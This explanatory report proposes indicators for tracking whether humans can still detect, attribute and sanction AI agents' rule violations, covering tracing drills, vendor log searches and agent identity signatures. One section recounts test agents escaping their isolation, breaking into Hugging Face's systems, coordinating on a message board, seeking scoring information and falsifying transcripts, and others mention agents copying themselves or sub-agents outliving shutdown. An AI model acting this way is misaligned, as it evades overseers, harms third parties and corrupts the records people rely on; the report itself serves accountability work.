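# Indicators for tracking erosion of human enforcement over AI agents

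## How human enforcement over AI agents works and how it can weaken

Human enforcement over AI agents is people's ability to set rules for agents, notice when an agent breaks one, trace the violation to someone responsible and impose a correction that takes effect. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, running code or buying things, with little step-by-step human direction. Companies and individuals now give agents work that employees used to do. Managers, contracts, courts and other institutions that hold employees to rules developed to deal with people, who act slowly, can be in only one place at a time and can usually be identified. People can measure how well those institutions work on agents, and this can change over time.

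Most agents today run on a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, defines such an agent as a system that works in a loop, planning how to make progress on a task, acting with the tools it has and observing the outcome. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and whom others can hold responsible for it. A rule is any limit on an agent's actions that someone has the standing to enforce. It may come from a statute, a contract, a marketplace's terms or the principal's own instructions. A violation is an action that breaks a rule, whether or not anyone notices and whether or not the principal wanted it. A consequence is a penalty or restriction that someone imposes because of the violation.

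### One purchase, followed through the chain

Suppose a dental practice lets an agent reorder supplies, with a limit of $500 per order. The practice registers that limit with the online marketplace where the agent shops, and the marketplace's terms require agents to stay within it. The agent then finds a bulk discount on gloves and places an order for $1,900. Reid and colleagues call this kind of failure an unsanctioned transaction. They say a common cause is that software checks the agent's authority when a task begins but not again at payment.

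Four things now have to happen before anyone can say that the rule was more than words. Together they make up the enforcement chain.

Enforcement begins with detection, which requires someone able to act on a violation to notice it. The marketplace's software might flag the order, or the practice's bookkeeper might spot the charge at the end of the month. A log entry that nobody reads is not enough. Having a person approve every order does not guarantee detection either. Reid and colleagues describe "consent fatigue", in which reviewers facing a stream of requests start to approve them by habit.

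The next step is attribution, which means linking the order to its principal. This is easy if the agent has its own login. It is much harder if a software vendor runs agents for forty dental practices through one shared account, because the marketplace can then see that an agent overspent but not which practice it was acting for.

Next, someone has to decide to impose a consequence. The marketplace could charge a restocking fee and suspend the practice's account for a month, or it could excuse a good customer. It might also decide that the practice is the wrong target. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on the economics of letting agents act through other companies' platforms, proposes that the agent's provider should be responsible for actions outside the scope the user authorised, and the account holder for knowingly overriding a required warning. The paper does not derive this split from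 its economic model, and other splits are possible. Under any of them, the inquiry starts by attributing the action to the principal, but another party may be held responsible.

Finally, the consequence has to take effect. The marketplace must collect the fee, and somebody must fix the spending check so that the agent does not repeat the order the following night. The practice can reverse the order on its own only while the marketplace allows cancellations. If that window is an hour and the bookkeeper notices after three weeks, the practice has to negotiate with the seller.

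The idea of treating these steps as one process predates AI agents. In *Strengthening the Weakest Links*, Akella and Cannon (2004) followed environmental enforcement cases in four countries from detection through arrest and prosecution to conviction, and found serious weaknesses at every step in every country. They also warned against repairing one step alone, because catching more poachers does little to discourage poaching if courts still convict very few of them.

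### From the chain to a number

The chain gives a simple formula for how often violations bring consequences:

**sanctioned-violation rate = detection rate × share of detected cases attributed × share of attributed cases given a consequence that takes effect**

The last factor counts a consequence only if it is both imposed and effective, so a fine that nobody collects counts as zero. If people detect half of all violations, attribute 60% of those to a principal, and impose an effective consequence in 40% of the attributed cases, the rate is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 12%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 violations in this case and in a second case, where each share has fallen by a tenth of its value, to 0.45, 0.54 and 0.36.

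| | Starting shares | Each share a tenth lower |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Detected | 500 | 450 |
| Attributed to a principal | 300 | 243 |
| Consequence takes effect | 120 | 87 |

The rate falls to about 8.7%. Enforcement as a whole is 27% weaker, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.73, but none of the three teams responsible for these steps would see anything alarming in its own figures.

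A loss of that size can make violations profitable. Suppose that ignoring the limit saves a buyer $100 per order in bulk discounts, and that the sanction costs $1,000. If 12% of violations are sanctioned, the expected cost of a violation is $120, so a buyer who does the arithmetic keeps to the limit. At 8.7%, the expected cost falls to $87, and overspending becomes profitable. For much the same reason, Akella and Cannon's framework includes one indicator for the disincentive that enforcement creates and another for the profit from breaking the law.

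The formula also shows how much improving any single step can raise the rate. With the starting shares, perfect detection would raise it from 12% to only 24%, because the later steps would still lose about three-quarters of the cases. If only 5% of attributed cases led to an effective consequence, the rate would be 3% even with perfect detection.

The multiplication holds whatever the causes, but only if each share is calculated from the cases that passed the previous step. For example, the share of all agent traffic that carries a verified identity would be the wrong figure for the attribution share, because agents that break rules may be concentrated in the traffic without one. The detection rate is harder to estimate because its denominator includes violations that nobody noticed. Estimating it usually requires an independent check, such as a seeded test, in which auditors plant a known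 violation to see whether anyone catches it.

A count of sanctions is therefore a poor substitute for the share of violations sanctioned. A regulator that sanctions 120 violations one year and 600 the next appears to have become five times as active. But if violations rose from 1,000 to 10,000 over the same period, the share sanctioned halved from 12% to 6%, and the number of unsanctioned violations rose from 880 to 9,400. Counts can also mislead in the other direction. If auditors look harder and detect 900 of 1,000 violations instead of 500, the published number of violations nearly doubles even though agents behave no worse than before. Counts still matter because each violation may have a victim, but they cannot show whether enforcement is keeping up with violations.

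### Consequences for principals and corrections to agents

In the dental example, the fee and the account suspension penalize the practice, while the repaired spending check changes what the agent can do. Either can happen without the other. Penalties for principals include fines, liability for damage and loss of access to a service. An operator can correct an agent by shutting it down, restricting its permissions or retraining its underlying model.

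When a human employee is sanctioned, the person who bears the sanction also decides what to do next. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop in which someone knows the law, acts, bears the consequence and adjusts. The loop also works for corporations, since they act through people. The paper argues that it breaks for an AI agent, because liability falls on a responsible person after the act and nothing corrects the agent before its next one. Blycha and colleagues have a stake in this diagnosis, since they propose their own system of registered agents as the remedy. The break is also less complete than they suggest, because a company that has just paid a fine has good reason to restrict its agent. But the company decides that separately and may act slowly or not at all, so whether it restricts the agent needs to be measured separately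 from whether it was sanctioned.

Legal cases over AI have so far targeted principals. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for false statements by its chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Blycha and colleagues cite the suit as a test of which safeguards count as adequate. The state has identified a defendant, but an enforcement record can count the suit as a consequence only if it leads to an order or settlement that OpenAI carries out.

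Enforcing the law against an AI agent's principal is not always possible, and it may not be enough. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that a principal whose identity is known may still be abroad, dead, hard to find or without assets that a court could take. They worry more that an agent may do harm even when its principal is careful. An employer who screens and supervises staff properly will sometimes still employ a criminal, and the law then punishes the employee. They want an equivalent for AI agents, through companies that humans own and AI systems run, which would have their own property to lose.

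That could work only if a penalty can influence an agent. Blycha and colleagues doubt that it can under present arrangements, because an agent has no body to confine, no assets and no fear. Arbel and colleagues argue, in effect, that fear is unnecessary because a competent agent pursuing a goal will avoid actions whose penalties set that goal back. Both positions are arguments rather than experimental results. Even if Arbel and colleagues are right, the penalty has to reach the agent that broke the rule. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company sometimes open a new one to escape its debts.

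Corrections do not depend on settling this dispute. A complete shutdown stops an agent whether or not it responds to incentives. But shutdowns can be incomplete. Reid and colleagues list cases in which an operator terminates a supervising agent and the sub-agents it created keep running. A marketplace can also block an agent without learning who its principal is. The formula above omits such blocks because it counts only cases that pass through attribution. Anyone building an indicator should record them separately and check whether the blocked agent came back under another name.

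### Authority as a matter of degree

In international relations, hierarchy means that some authority can enforce rules on others, and anarchy means that none can. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) centres on this contrast and treats relations between states as anarchic because no government stands above them. David Lake's *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) instead treats authority as a matter of degree. One state may have the right to direct another's alliances but not its trade, and its authority grows with the range of actions it can legitimately command. Nobody can observe such a right directly, so Lake uses proxies. The companion article *Regional hierarchy* (2009) describes four for the authority of the United States over another country: the number of American troops stationed there per head of population, how few allies it has that are not also American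 allies, how tightly it ties its currency to the dollar, and how much it trades with the United States compared with other great powers. The proxies have known faults. The alliance measure, for example, relies on formal treaties, so it misses Israel and Saudi Arabia. The proxies can also change independently of one another, as in Western Europe, where American economic authority had vanished by the mid-1970s on Lake's measures while the troops and the alliance remained.

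Authority over AI agents varies similarly, and it can change for a single agent within hours. Reid and colleagues distinguish settings where one organisation governs every agent, those where several organisations have agreed on common rules, and open environments with no central authority. The dental practice's agent is in the first when it checks the stockroom inventory and in the second when it shops on the marketplace. If it follows a seller's link to an outside website, it may be in the third, where the marketplace's spending rule does not apply.

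Enforcement can weaken gradually or suddenly. In gradual erosion, it declines slowly, with no single moment of failure. In the worked example, if each of the three shares lost a tenth of its value every year, the sanctioned-violation rate would fall from 12% to about 2.5% in five years. In a sudden break, enforcement collapses rapidly after seeming to hold for a time. The rate might stay near 12% for those five years and then drop almost to zero within weeks, for instance because an identity system that every attribution depended on stopped working.

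## Measuring the share of agent actions traceable to a responsible person

An enforcer can test attribution directly by taking a sample of agent actions, trying to find out who is responsible for each, and calculating the share that can be traced. The result depends heavily on what counts as success. A search might end at an account name, a registered company, or a person whom a court can order to pay, and these are not equally useful for enforcing a rule.

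Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin" identification for tying every action of an AI system to some human principal. They compare it with the know-your-customer rules in finance, which tie transactions to identifiable people so that investigators can detect fraud and money laundering.

### Levels of traceability

The table illustrates four levels with the dental practice's $1,900 glove order. The operator is whoever runs the agent, in this case a software vendor serving forty practices.

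| Level | What an investigator can establish | The glove order |
|---|---|---|
| Account visible | Which account the agent used | The order came through the software vendor's shared account |
| Operator verified | Which real company or person runs the agent | The marketplace has checked the vendor's company registration |
| Delegation recorded | Who gave the agent this task | The vendor's records link the order to one practice and its office manager |
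| Principal reachable | Whether the principal will respond and is within reach of a penalty | The practice answers its mail and has assets in the same country |

An action counts at a level only if it also meets every level above it in the table. Each level makes a different response possible. The marketplace can block the agent if its account is visible. If the operator has been verified through documents, a cryptographic signature or a registry entry, the marketplace can complain to a real company. Charging the practice requires a record of the delegation, and collecting the money requires a principal within reach.

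A name that an agent gives itself does not reach even the lowest level. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with a story set in 2030, in which a homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. An AI agent identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had authorised one of the routes, but nobody admits to running it, and some of the other AI agents involved stopped running months ago.

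Even genuine accounts can be a poor guide to the number of people behind them. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or one person for every 88 agents. The ratio alone is not enough to measure traceability, which would be nearly complete if those people ran all the agents but nearly absent if most of the agents had no identifiable principal.

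### Why the trail stops inside an organisation

An organisation may know which agent acted but not on whose behalf. Reid and colleagues give three causes. Agents acting for different principals may share credentials, for example by logging in through one service account. An agent may serve many people without recording who requested each task. Or the organisation's identity system may not link each agent to an accountable person. In each case, an investigator can usually see an account and often verify the operator, but finds no usable record of the delegation. Reid and colleagues regard these as gaps in control rather than unsolved problems, because mature identity standards already offer ways to close them.

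Traceability failures are harder to fix when many agents contribute to an outcome, because the harm may come from a series of individually reasonable actions, with no decisive step. An investigator should name all the principals involved in such cases. If the test requires a single name, the investigator will either fail to give one or blame a scapegoat. When the agents belong to different companies, each company has records of its own part, and investigators may have no common identifier for linking those records.

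A survey of 228 respondents by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives some idea of how common the simpler gaps are. Of the respondents' organisations, 68% could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's, 43% used shared service accounts for agents, and 31% let agents run under human identities. This last practice can make traceability look better than it is. If an agent logs in as the office manager and places an order, the record carries the manager's name, but nobody can tell from it which of them placed the order.

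The survey's sponsor, Aembit, sells software for managing the identities and access rights of programs and agents, so it stands to gain from alarming answers. The figures may be right, but they need independent confirmation. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about plus or minus six percentage points.

The larger problem is that the survey gives the share of organisations, while an indicator of traceability should measure the share of actions. Suppose that 68 of 100 organisations cannot tell agents from people, as in the survey. If each of those 68 runs 100 agent actions a day and each of the other 32 runs 10,000, the 68 account for 2% of all actions. If the volumes are reversed, they account for more than 99%. The survey is consistent with both cases. An organisation that cannot always tell agents from people may also trace most of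 its agents' actions correctly, so even weighting the survey by volume would not give the share traced.

### Evidence split between the victim and the model vendor

Someone outside the organisation who is harmed by an agent starts with less information. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to evidence being split between the victim and the model vendor, the company that hosts the agent's language model. The victim sees the agent's messages or network traffic and the accounts it used, but none of this identifies the vendor or the customer paying for the model. The vendor has logs that tie every request to a customer account, but it sees only the text that enters and leaves the model, so it cannot tell which of its many simultaneous sessions the victim is complaining about.

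They propose that an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, place a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it and note the time. The body then asks vendors to search their logs for that text within a narrow time window. A vendor that finds a match can warn or suspend the customer, or pass on the details through a legal process. Each vendor searches its own logs, so the requesting body does not see other customers' sessions. The text only needs to be unique within the window. For the glove order, the marketplace could probably use the order number in its own confirmation message.

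Chocron and colleagues tested the method on agents whose operators did not try to avoid identification. The tests used 200,000 synthetic conversations, web pages from a public archive, and an agent solving 15 hacking exercises on isolated servers. Searching for exact codes worked almost perfectly, recovering every reference code placed in a conversation and every random identifier placed in a server's response during the exercises. On web pages, the main weakness was that the code did not always reach the model. The eight codes with the best results reached it more than 60% of the time even in the least favourable conditions.

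A code is less suitable for phone calls, where speech recognition may garble it. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tried combinations of five broader features, such as topic and tone, which a trained classifier looks for in the logs.

| Setting | Marked sessions or pages found | Unmarked ones wrongly matched | Unmarked ones tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 180,000 |
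| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | about 200,000 |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 150 |

The wrong-match column matters most for attribution. If 10,000 conversations were under way in the search window, a 1.5% rate would produce about 150 wrong matches along with the right one. Stricter matching on web pages cut wrong matches from 10.6% to 2.0%, but it also lowered the share of marked pages found to 86.3%. Feature matching therefore produces leads for a person to check, and a tracing measure should not count a lead as a successful trace. The detection rates may also be somewhat too high, because the marked examples in the web and hacking settings were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the classifier more material.

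Searching for exact codes appears to take little computation. In trials on 2,000 to 13,000 documents, search time grew in proportion to the number of documents, and searching tokenised text, the form that models process, was about twice as fast as searching character by character. A vendor has to search only the sessions active in the window, so search time depends on the number of those sessions rather than the size of its whole archive. However, the trials did not use a vendor's real logs, and a large vendor may have far more than 13,000 sessions to search.

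The method covers only agents whose models run on a vendor's servers, including open models that a hosting company serves. If the operator runs the model entirely on its own infrastructure, there is no vendor log to search. The method also traces an action only as far as the vendor's customer account, which may identify the operator but not the principal.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, each held half of the evidence about an attack by AI agents. Nobody connected the two halves for days, although Hugging Face was actively investigating and OpenAI cooperated once it saw the connection. OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it meant the agents to be isolated from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's later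 technical report, agents reached the internet from 8 July by exploiting a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in its production system, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of the agents' behaviour. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

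Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI monitoring, contained it, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events. The company could establish in great detail what the attacker had done, but it did not know who the attacker was, which model had driven the agents, or even whether the model was hosted or one that anyone could download. A later reconstruction, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

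On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an internal alert led OpenAI's security staff to unexpected agent activity on the company's systems, but they saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its investigators had found that the attacker took them. The investigators had also come across the same outside account and the hostname of OpenAI's package service. Hugging Face therefore already had a clue to the attacker's identity, but it led to an attribution only when the two companies compared their findings.

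By then, nine days had passed since the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and a week since the intrusion ended. When OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July, it acknowledged that Hugging Face had begun containing the attack before the two teams made contact. Attribution came too late to help stop the intrusion, but it allowed OpenAI to shut down the models involved and identified a company from which people could seek redress. California has since sued OpenAI.

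OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. On 27 June its responders traced suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the package service. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and the tests resumed two days later. Until then, many agents had shared one credential for the service by design, which is the first cause that Reid and colleagues list. An investigator could not tell from a login with that credential alone which agent was responsible.

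The records of the agents' activity were not fully reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. An investigator therefore needs at least one record that the agent cannot alter. Tracing the attack to OpenAI also did not settle why it happened. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents were trying to steal the solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly seeking information on how the test was scored. A record of the delegated task, which was to solve the benchmark, helps separate what the principal asked for from what the agents did.

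METR did not examine OpenAI's investigation, so the dates of the internal alerts and the eventual match come mainly from OpenAI's own account, though they are consistent with Hugging Face's disclosure. This was also in some ways an easy case, because OpenAI was both the operator and the model vendor, held extensive logs, and came forward. The kind of log search that Chocron and colleagues propose might have shortened the delay, but only if OpenAI had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions.

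### Running a tracing drill

A tracing drill measures how often people can do in practice what Hugging Face could not do in its first week. Reid and colleagues suggest a related exercise within a single organisation. Reviewers receive a sample of completed workflows and reconstruct what happened and why, while someone measures their accuracy, the time they take and the handoffs between agents that they miss. A tracing drill adds a deadline and starts from the position of an outsider:

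1. Choose actions from the records of those on the receiving end, such as marketplaces, banks and websites. Operators' logs leave out the agents whose operators keep no logs. Keep the actions that nobody can classify as human or agent and report them separately, since dropping them would remove some of the hardest cases.
2. Sort the actions by how much is at stake and draw a random sample from each group.
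3. Give the tracers only what an affected outsider would have, such as a time, an account name and the content of a message, and set a deadline of perhaps 72 hours.
4. Check their answers. Contact each principal they name and ask for confirmation. Add some seeded actions whose principals the auditors already know, to find out how often the tracers name the wrong person.
5. Publish the share of actions that reached each level by the deadline, together with the reasons for the failures.

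Suppose that a drill on 200 actions gives these results:

| Level | Actions traced | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Account visible | 190 | 95% |
| Operator verified | 150 | 75% |
| Delegation recorded | 90 | 45% |
| Principal reachable | 70 | 35% |

An organisation could truthfully advertise the 95%, but someone trying to collect a fine would care about the 35%. The largest loss, 60 actions, occurs between verifying the operator and finding a record of the delegation, so better record-keeping by operators would help more than stricter checks when they open accounts. The relevant level for the attribution share in the enforcement chain is a recorded delegation. The drill needs a separate sample drawn from detected violations.

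The deadline for a trace should depend on how enforcers need to use it. A trace that comes too late to cancel an order may still support a penalty. The Hugging Face attack would count as untraced in a 72-hour drill but as traced in a two-week one. Publishing results for both deadlines would show whether tracing is slowing before it starts to fail altogether.

Large incidents also complicate the sampling. If 50 of the sampled actions came from one attack like this, they would amount to one case, because identifying the operator would trace them all. The published result should include the number of separate operators in the sample, and the margin of error should account for the clustering.

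### Keeping high-stakes actions visible

Most agent actions are trivial, so a simple average mostly reflects how well people trace trivial actions. If 100 of 10,000 actions have high stakes, such as large payments or changes to medical records, those 100 make up only 1% of the average.

| | Actions | Traced | Share traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 9,900 | 9,405 | 95% |
| High stakes | 100 | 20 | 20% |
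| All | 10,000 | 9,425 | 94% |

The overall figure looks reassuring even though four out of five high-stakes actions are untraceable. If tracing failed for every high-stakes action, the figure would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. It can even rise while tracing of high-stakes actions gets worse. If the number of low-stakes actions doubled and the share of high-stakes actions traced halved to 10%, the overall share would rise from 94.3% to 94.6%.

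Weighting actions by value reveals the problem. If the low-stakes actions are worth $20 each and the high-stakes ones $50,000, people can trace only 23% of the total value. But that figure depends on putting a price on every action, which is difficult when an action involves a medical record or a leaked password. Publishing separate figures for the two groups avoids this difficulty and makes it easier to see where tracing is failing.

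To report a separate figure for high-stakes actions, auditors need to sample them separately. A simple random sample of 200 from these 10,000 actions would contain about two high-stakes actions on average, with a 13% chance of containing none. Since there are only 100 high-stakes actions in total, the auditors could try to trace them all.

They should also fix the definition of high stakes before the drill begins, using criteria such as the sum involved and whether anyone can reverse the action. If an operator reclassified 30 of its untraced high-stakes actions as low-stakes afterwards, the traced share of high-stakes actions would rise from 20% to 29% without anyone tracing another action.

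## Measuring the adoption of agent identity systems

A tracing drill is thorough but slow, because people have to trace every sampled action. Adoption of agent identity systems is easier to track, since software can count every day how many agents carry an identity that others can verify. But a valid identity does not always lead to the principal, and the agents without one may be those that enforcers most need to trace. Adoption figures therefore need carefully chosen denominators and regular comparison with drill results.

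### What an agent ID can contain

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent ID as, at minimum, a unique identifier for one agent instance, which is an agent running for a particular user with its own tools, memory and history. If two dental practices use the same agent software, a marketplace should be able to block one practice's agent without blocking the other's.

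The identifier may link to a person or company whose identity someone has checked, which Chan and colleagues call identity binding. It may also carry certificates, which are claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy its user has given it. An investigator could use the ID to connect sub-agents to the agent that created them, or to notice that one agent had harmed people on several platforms. Login tokens cannot do this because each works with only one service.

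The value of a certificate depends on the checks behind it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. If agent certificates are as easy to get, untrustworthy operators may be the most likely to seek them.

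Guidance on managing agents now commonly includes a principle called traceable identity. Each agent has a unique, verifiable identifier and credentials that allow only specified actions, expire after a set time and cannot be transferred to another agent. This lets the other party to a transaction check whom it is dealing with, investigators attribute actions afterwards, and operators stop an agent that malfunctions. China's internet regulator went further in a 2026 guide, calling for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates.

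Such a platform would make registered agents easy to count, but a count of IDs is a poor measure of adoption because many systems create an agent for one task and delete it minutes later. A company that issues 10,000 IDs to such agents in a day has not necessarily made more of its activity traceable than a company with ten permanent agents. The share of actions that carry a verified identity is a better measure.

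### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets websites verify which service an automated visitor comes from. Sites have usually relied on the user-agent string, a label that a program sends with each request and that any other program can copy. They also check internet addresses, but many customers of a cloud provider may share those. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a digital signature instead. It works as follows:

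1. The operator generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone.
2. It publishes the public key in a file on its own website.
3. The agent's software uses the private key to sign each request it sends. The request carries the signature, its creation and expiry times, a code identifying the key, and the web address that leads to the key file.
4. The receiving site fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature. A match shows that someone holding a private key for that address produced it.
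5. The site decides whether to serve, slow down or block the request.

A site can leave the checking to a company whose network carries its traffic, such as Cloudflare or Akamai.

A verified signature identifies the holder of a key but not the principal. Meunier and Major write that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent". It also does not show that anyone authorised the request. For the $1,900 glove order, the marketplace would learn that the request came from the software vendor's web address, but not which of the forty practices wanted the gloves. If the vendor rents web browsers from another company, the signature may identify only that company. On the levels of traceability described earlier, a signature reaches the second level only if someone has also established which company controls the address.

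An operator with a bad record can also abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major acknowledge that nothing prevents this, because they wrote the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

A site also cannot be certain that a verified request came from the operator. The minimum signature covers the name of the receiving site but not the page or order. Someone who captures the signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. The protocol has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately, so the operator can only remove it from the key file and wait for sites to refresh their stored copies.

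### Standards status and signers

The protocol is still a draft. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, adopted Meunier and Major's document on 1 September 2026. According to the charter page, IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group had planned to submit its main specifications for approval by April. The charter excludes authenticating the user behind an agent and detecting bots that do not take part, both of which are important for enforcement.

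Some companies started signing requests without waiting for the standard. In August 2025 Cloudflare, where Meunier works, announced its first group of "signed agents". Lee's *The age of agents* lists ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Under Cloudflare's definition, an end user generally directs the agent, but the platform it runs on must sign the requests. For most signed agents, the signature therefore identifies the platform rather than the principal.

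*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven agents published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that a site could check, while six used strings like Chrome's and connected from home or local IP addresses, much as a person would.

A declared agent identifies itself to the site as automated, with a signature or a recognisable label. Declaring is voluntary, and an undeclared agent's requests may look like those of a person using a browser. Signing is a further step, so a declared agent may be unsigned.

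More companies have since adopted Web Bot Auth. Google's *Changelog* dates its first guidance on the protocol to 4 May 2026, and specification.website's guide *Web Bot Auth* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity among the companies that publish keys. But Google signs only some of the requests from its user agent for AI agents, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. The number of companies that have adopted the protocol could therefore grow much faster than the share of traffic they sign.

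### The signed share that nobody publishes

No organisation appears to publish the share of agent traffic that carries a valid signature. Cloudflare is best placed to do so. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) reports that more than 20% of the web is behind Cloudflare's network and that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, but it doesn't give the share of agent traffic that is signed. Cloudflare's public statistics site, Radar, already has much of the data needed. An entry in its bot directory can show a bot's traffic, the address of its key file, and whether its operator or an end user controls it.

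Radar also charts the "adoption of AI agent standards", which Cloudflare (2026) describes as a measure of how websites adopt them. The chart is based on scans of the 200,000 top domains, according to Cloudflare's *AI Insights*. People could easily mistake it for the missing figure, but a shop that makes its pages easier for agents to use could raise the line even if no agent had signed a request.

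Akamai also checks signatures, so it could publish a share for its own network. Google and other operators could publish the share of their own agents' requests that they sign. None of these figures would cover the whole web, but a consistent series from one large network would still show a trend.

Publishers would need to decide which bots to include and what to count. Fortune (2026) cites figures from the cybersecurity firm HUMAN Security in which crawlers collecting training data make up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic. The share of all AI traffic that is signed would mostly describe those crawlers, so publishers would need a separate figure for agents that act for users. An agent comparing prices may also send hundreds of requests before it places one order, so publishers should report orders, payments and account changes separately, much as a tracing drill separates high-stakes actions.

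### Registries inside organisations

Many agents never visit a public website, and for those the nearest equivalent to a signature is an entry in their organisation's own registry. The Cloud Security Alliance has run two surveys relevant to these registries. Companies selling related products commissioned both, a weakness they share with the Alliance's earlier survey on telling agents from people.

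Strata, which sells identity-management software, commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's survey *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). In it, 21% of organisations had a real-time registry or inventory of their agents, 32% had records that were not real-time, 32% planned to build a registry within a year, and 8% had none. If all those with plans built a real-time registry, the 21% would rise to 53% by early 2027, and a repeat survey could show how many did. A registry would not be enough to attribute actions to individual agents, however, because shared service accounts were among the most common ways for agents to log in, and an action taken through one may match several entries.

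The other survey, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) released in April, drew 418 responses from IT and security professionals in January. Token Security, which sells software for discovering and controlling agents, paid for it and helped write the questionnaire. In the year before the survey, 82% of respondents had discovered agents they had not known about, and 41% had done so several times.

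The Alliance's public summaries do not include the exact question behind either figure, and the summary of the Strata survey omits the sample size. Anyone tracking these numbers should get the full questionnaires, because small differences in wording could change the results. For example, "Do you keep an inventory of agents?" would probably get more positive answers than "Does your inventory list every agent now running?"

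The 82% is also hard to interpret. The press release presents it as the share of enterprises with unknown agents in their systems, but respondents reported agents they had found and may since have registered or shut down. Organisations that don't search won't find any, so better searching could raise the figure even as the number of unknown agents falls. The Alliance sees a contradiction between this figure and the 68% of respondents who were highly confident in their visibility into their agents. If everyone answered both questions, at least half of the respondents were highly confident and had also found unknown agents. Some of them may be overconfident, but others may be confident because their searches work.

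An organisation can measure its registry's coverage more directly by comparing the registry with a search made without consulting it. Suppose a registry lists 200 running agents, and a scan of network traffic finds 150, of which 90 are on the list. The estimated coverage is 90 out of 150, or 60%, which implies about 333 agents in total. The true coverage is probably lower if the scan tends to miss the same agents as the registry, such as those that staff run on their own laptops. Auditors should also remove entries for agents that no longer run. Only 21% of respondents to the April survey had a formal process for retiring agents, so many registries may contain such entries.

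### How adoption can rise while traceability falls

The signed share of declared agents is the easiest adoption figure to produce, because sites can recognise both groups. It can also be badly misleading. Suppose that it triples in a year while more agents stop declaring themselves:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Declared agents as a share of all agents | 80% | 25% |
| Signed agents as a share of declared agents | 10% | 30% |
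| Signed agents as a share of all agents | 8% | 7.5% |

The last row is the product of the other two. The share of agents with a verifiable identity has fallen slightly, although anyone who saw only the middle row would conclude that identification was improving quickly.

Even the last row understates the damage, because declared agents without signatures are still easier to trace than undeclared ones. Suppose that investigators can find the operator of 90% of signed agents, 60% of declared but unsigned agents and 10% of undeclared agents. For every 10,000 agents, the results would be:

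| | Operator found | Agents, first year | Traced | Agents, second year | Traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 90% | 800 | 720 | 750 | 675 |
| Declared, unsigned | 60% | 7,200 | 4,320 | 1,750 | 1,050 |
| Undeclared | 10% | 2,000 | 200 | 7,500 | 750 |
| All | | 10,000 | 5,240 | 10,000 | 2,475 |

The share of agents that investigators can trace falls from 52% to 25%, mainly because many moved from the second row to the third. An adoption report should therefore include the declared share.

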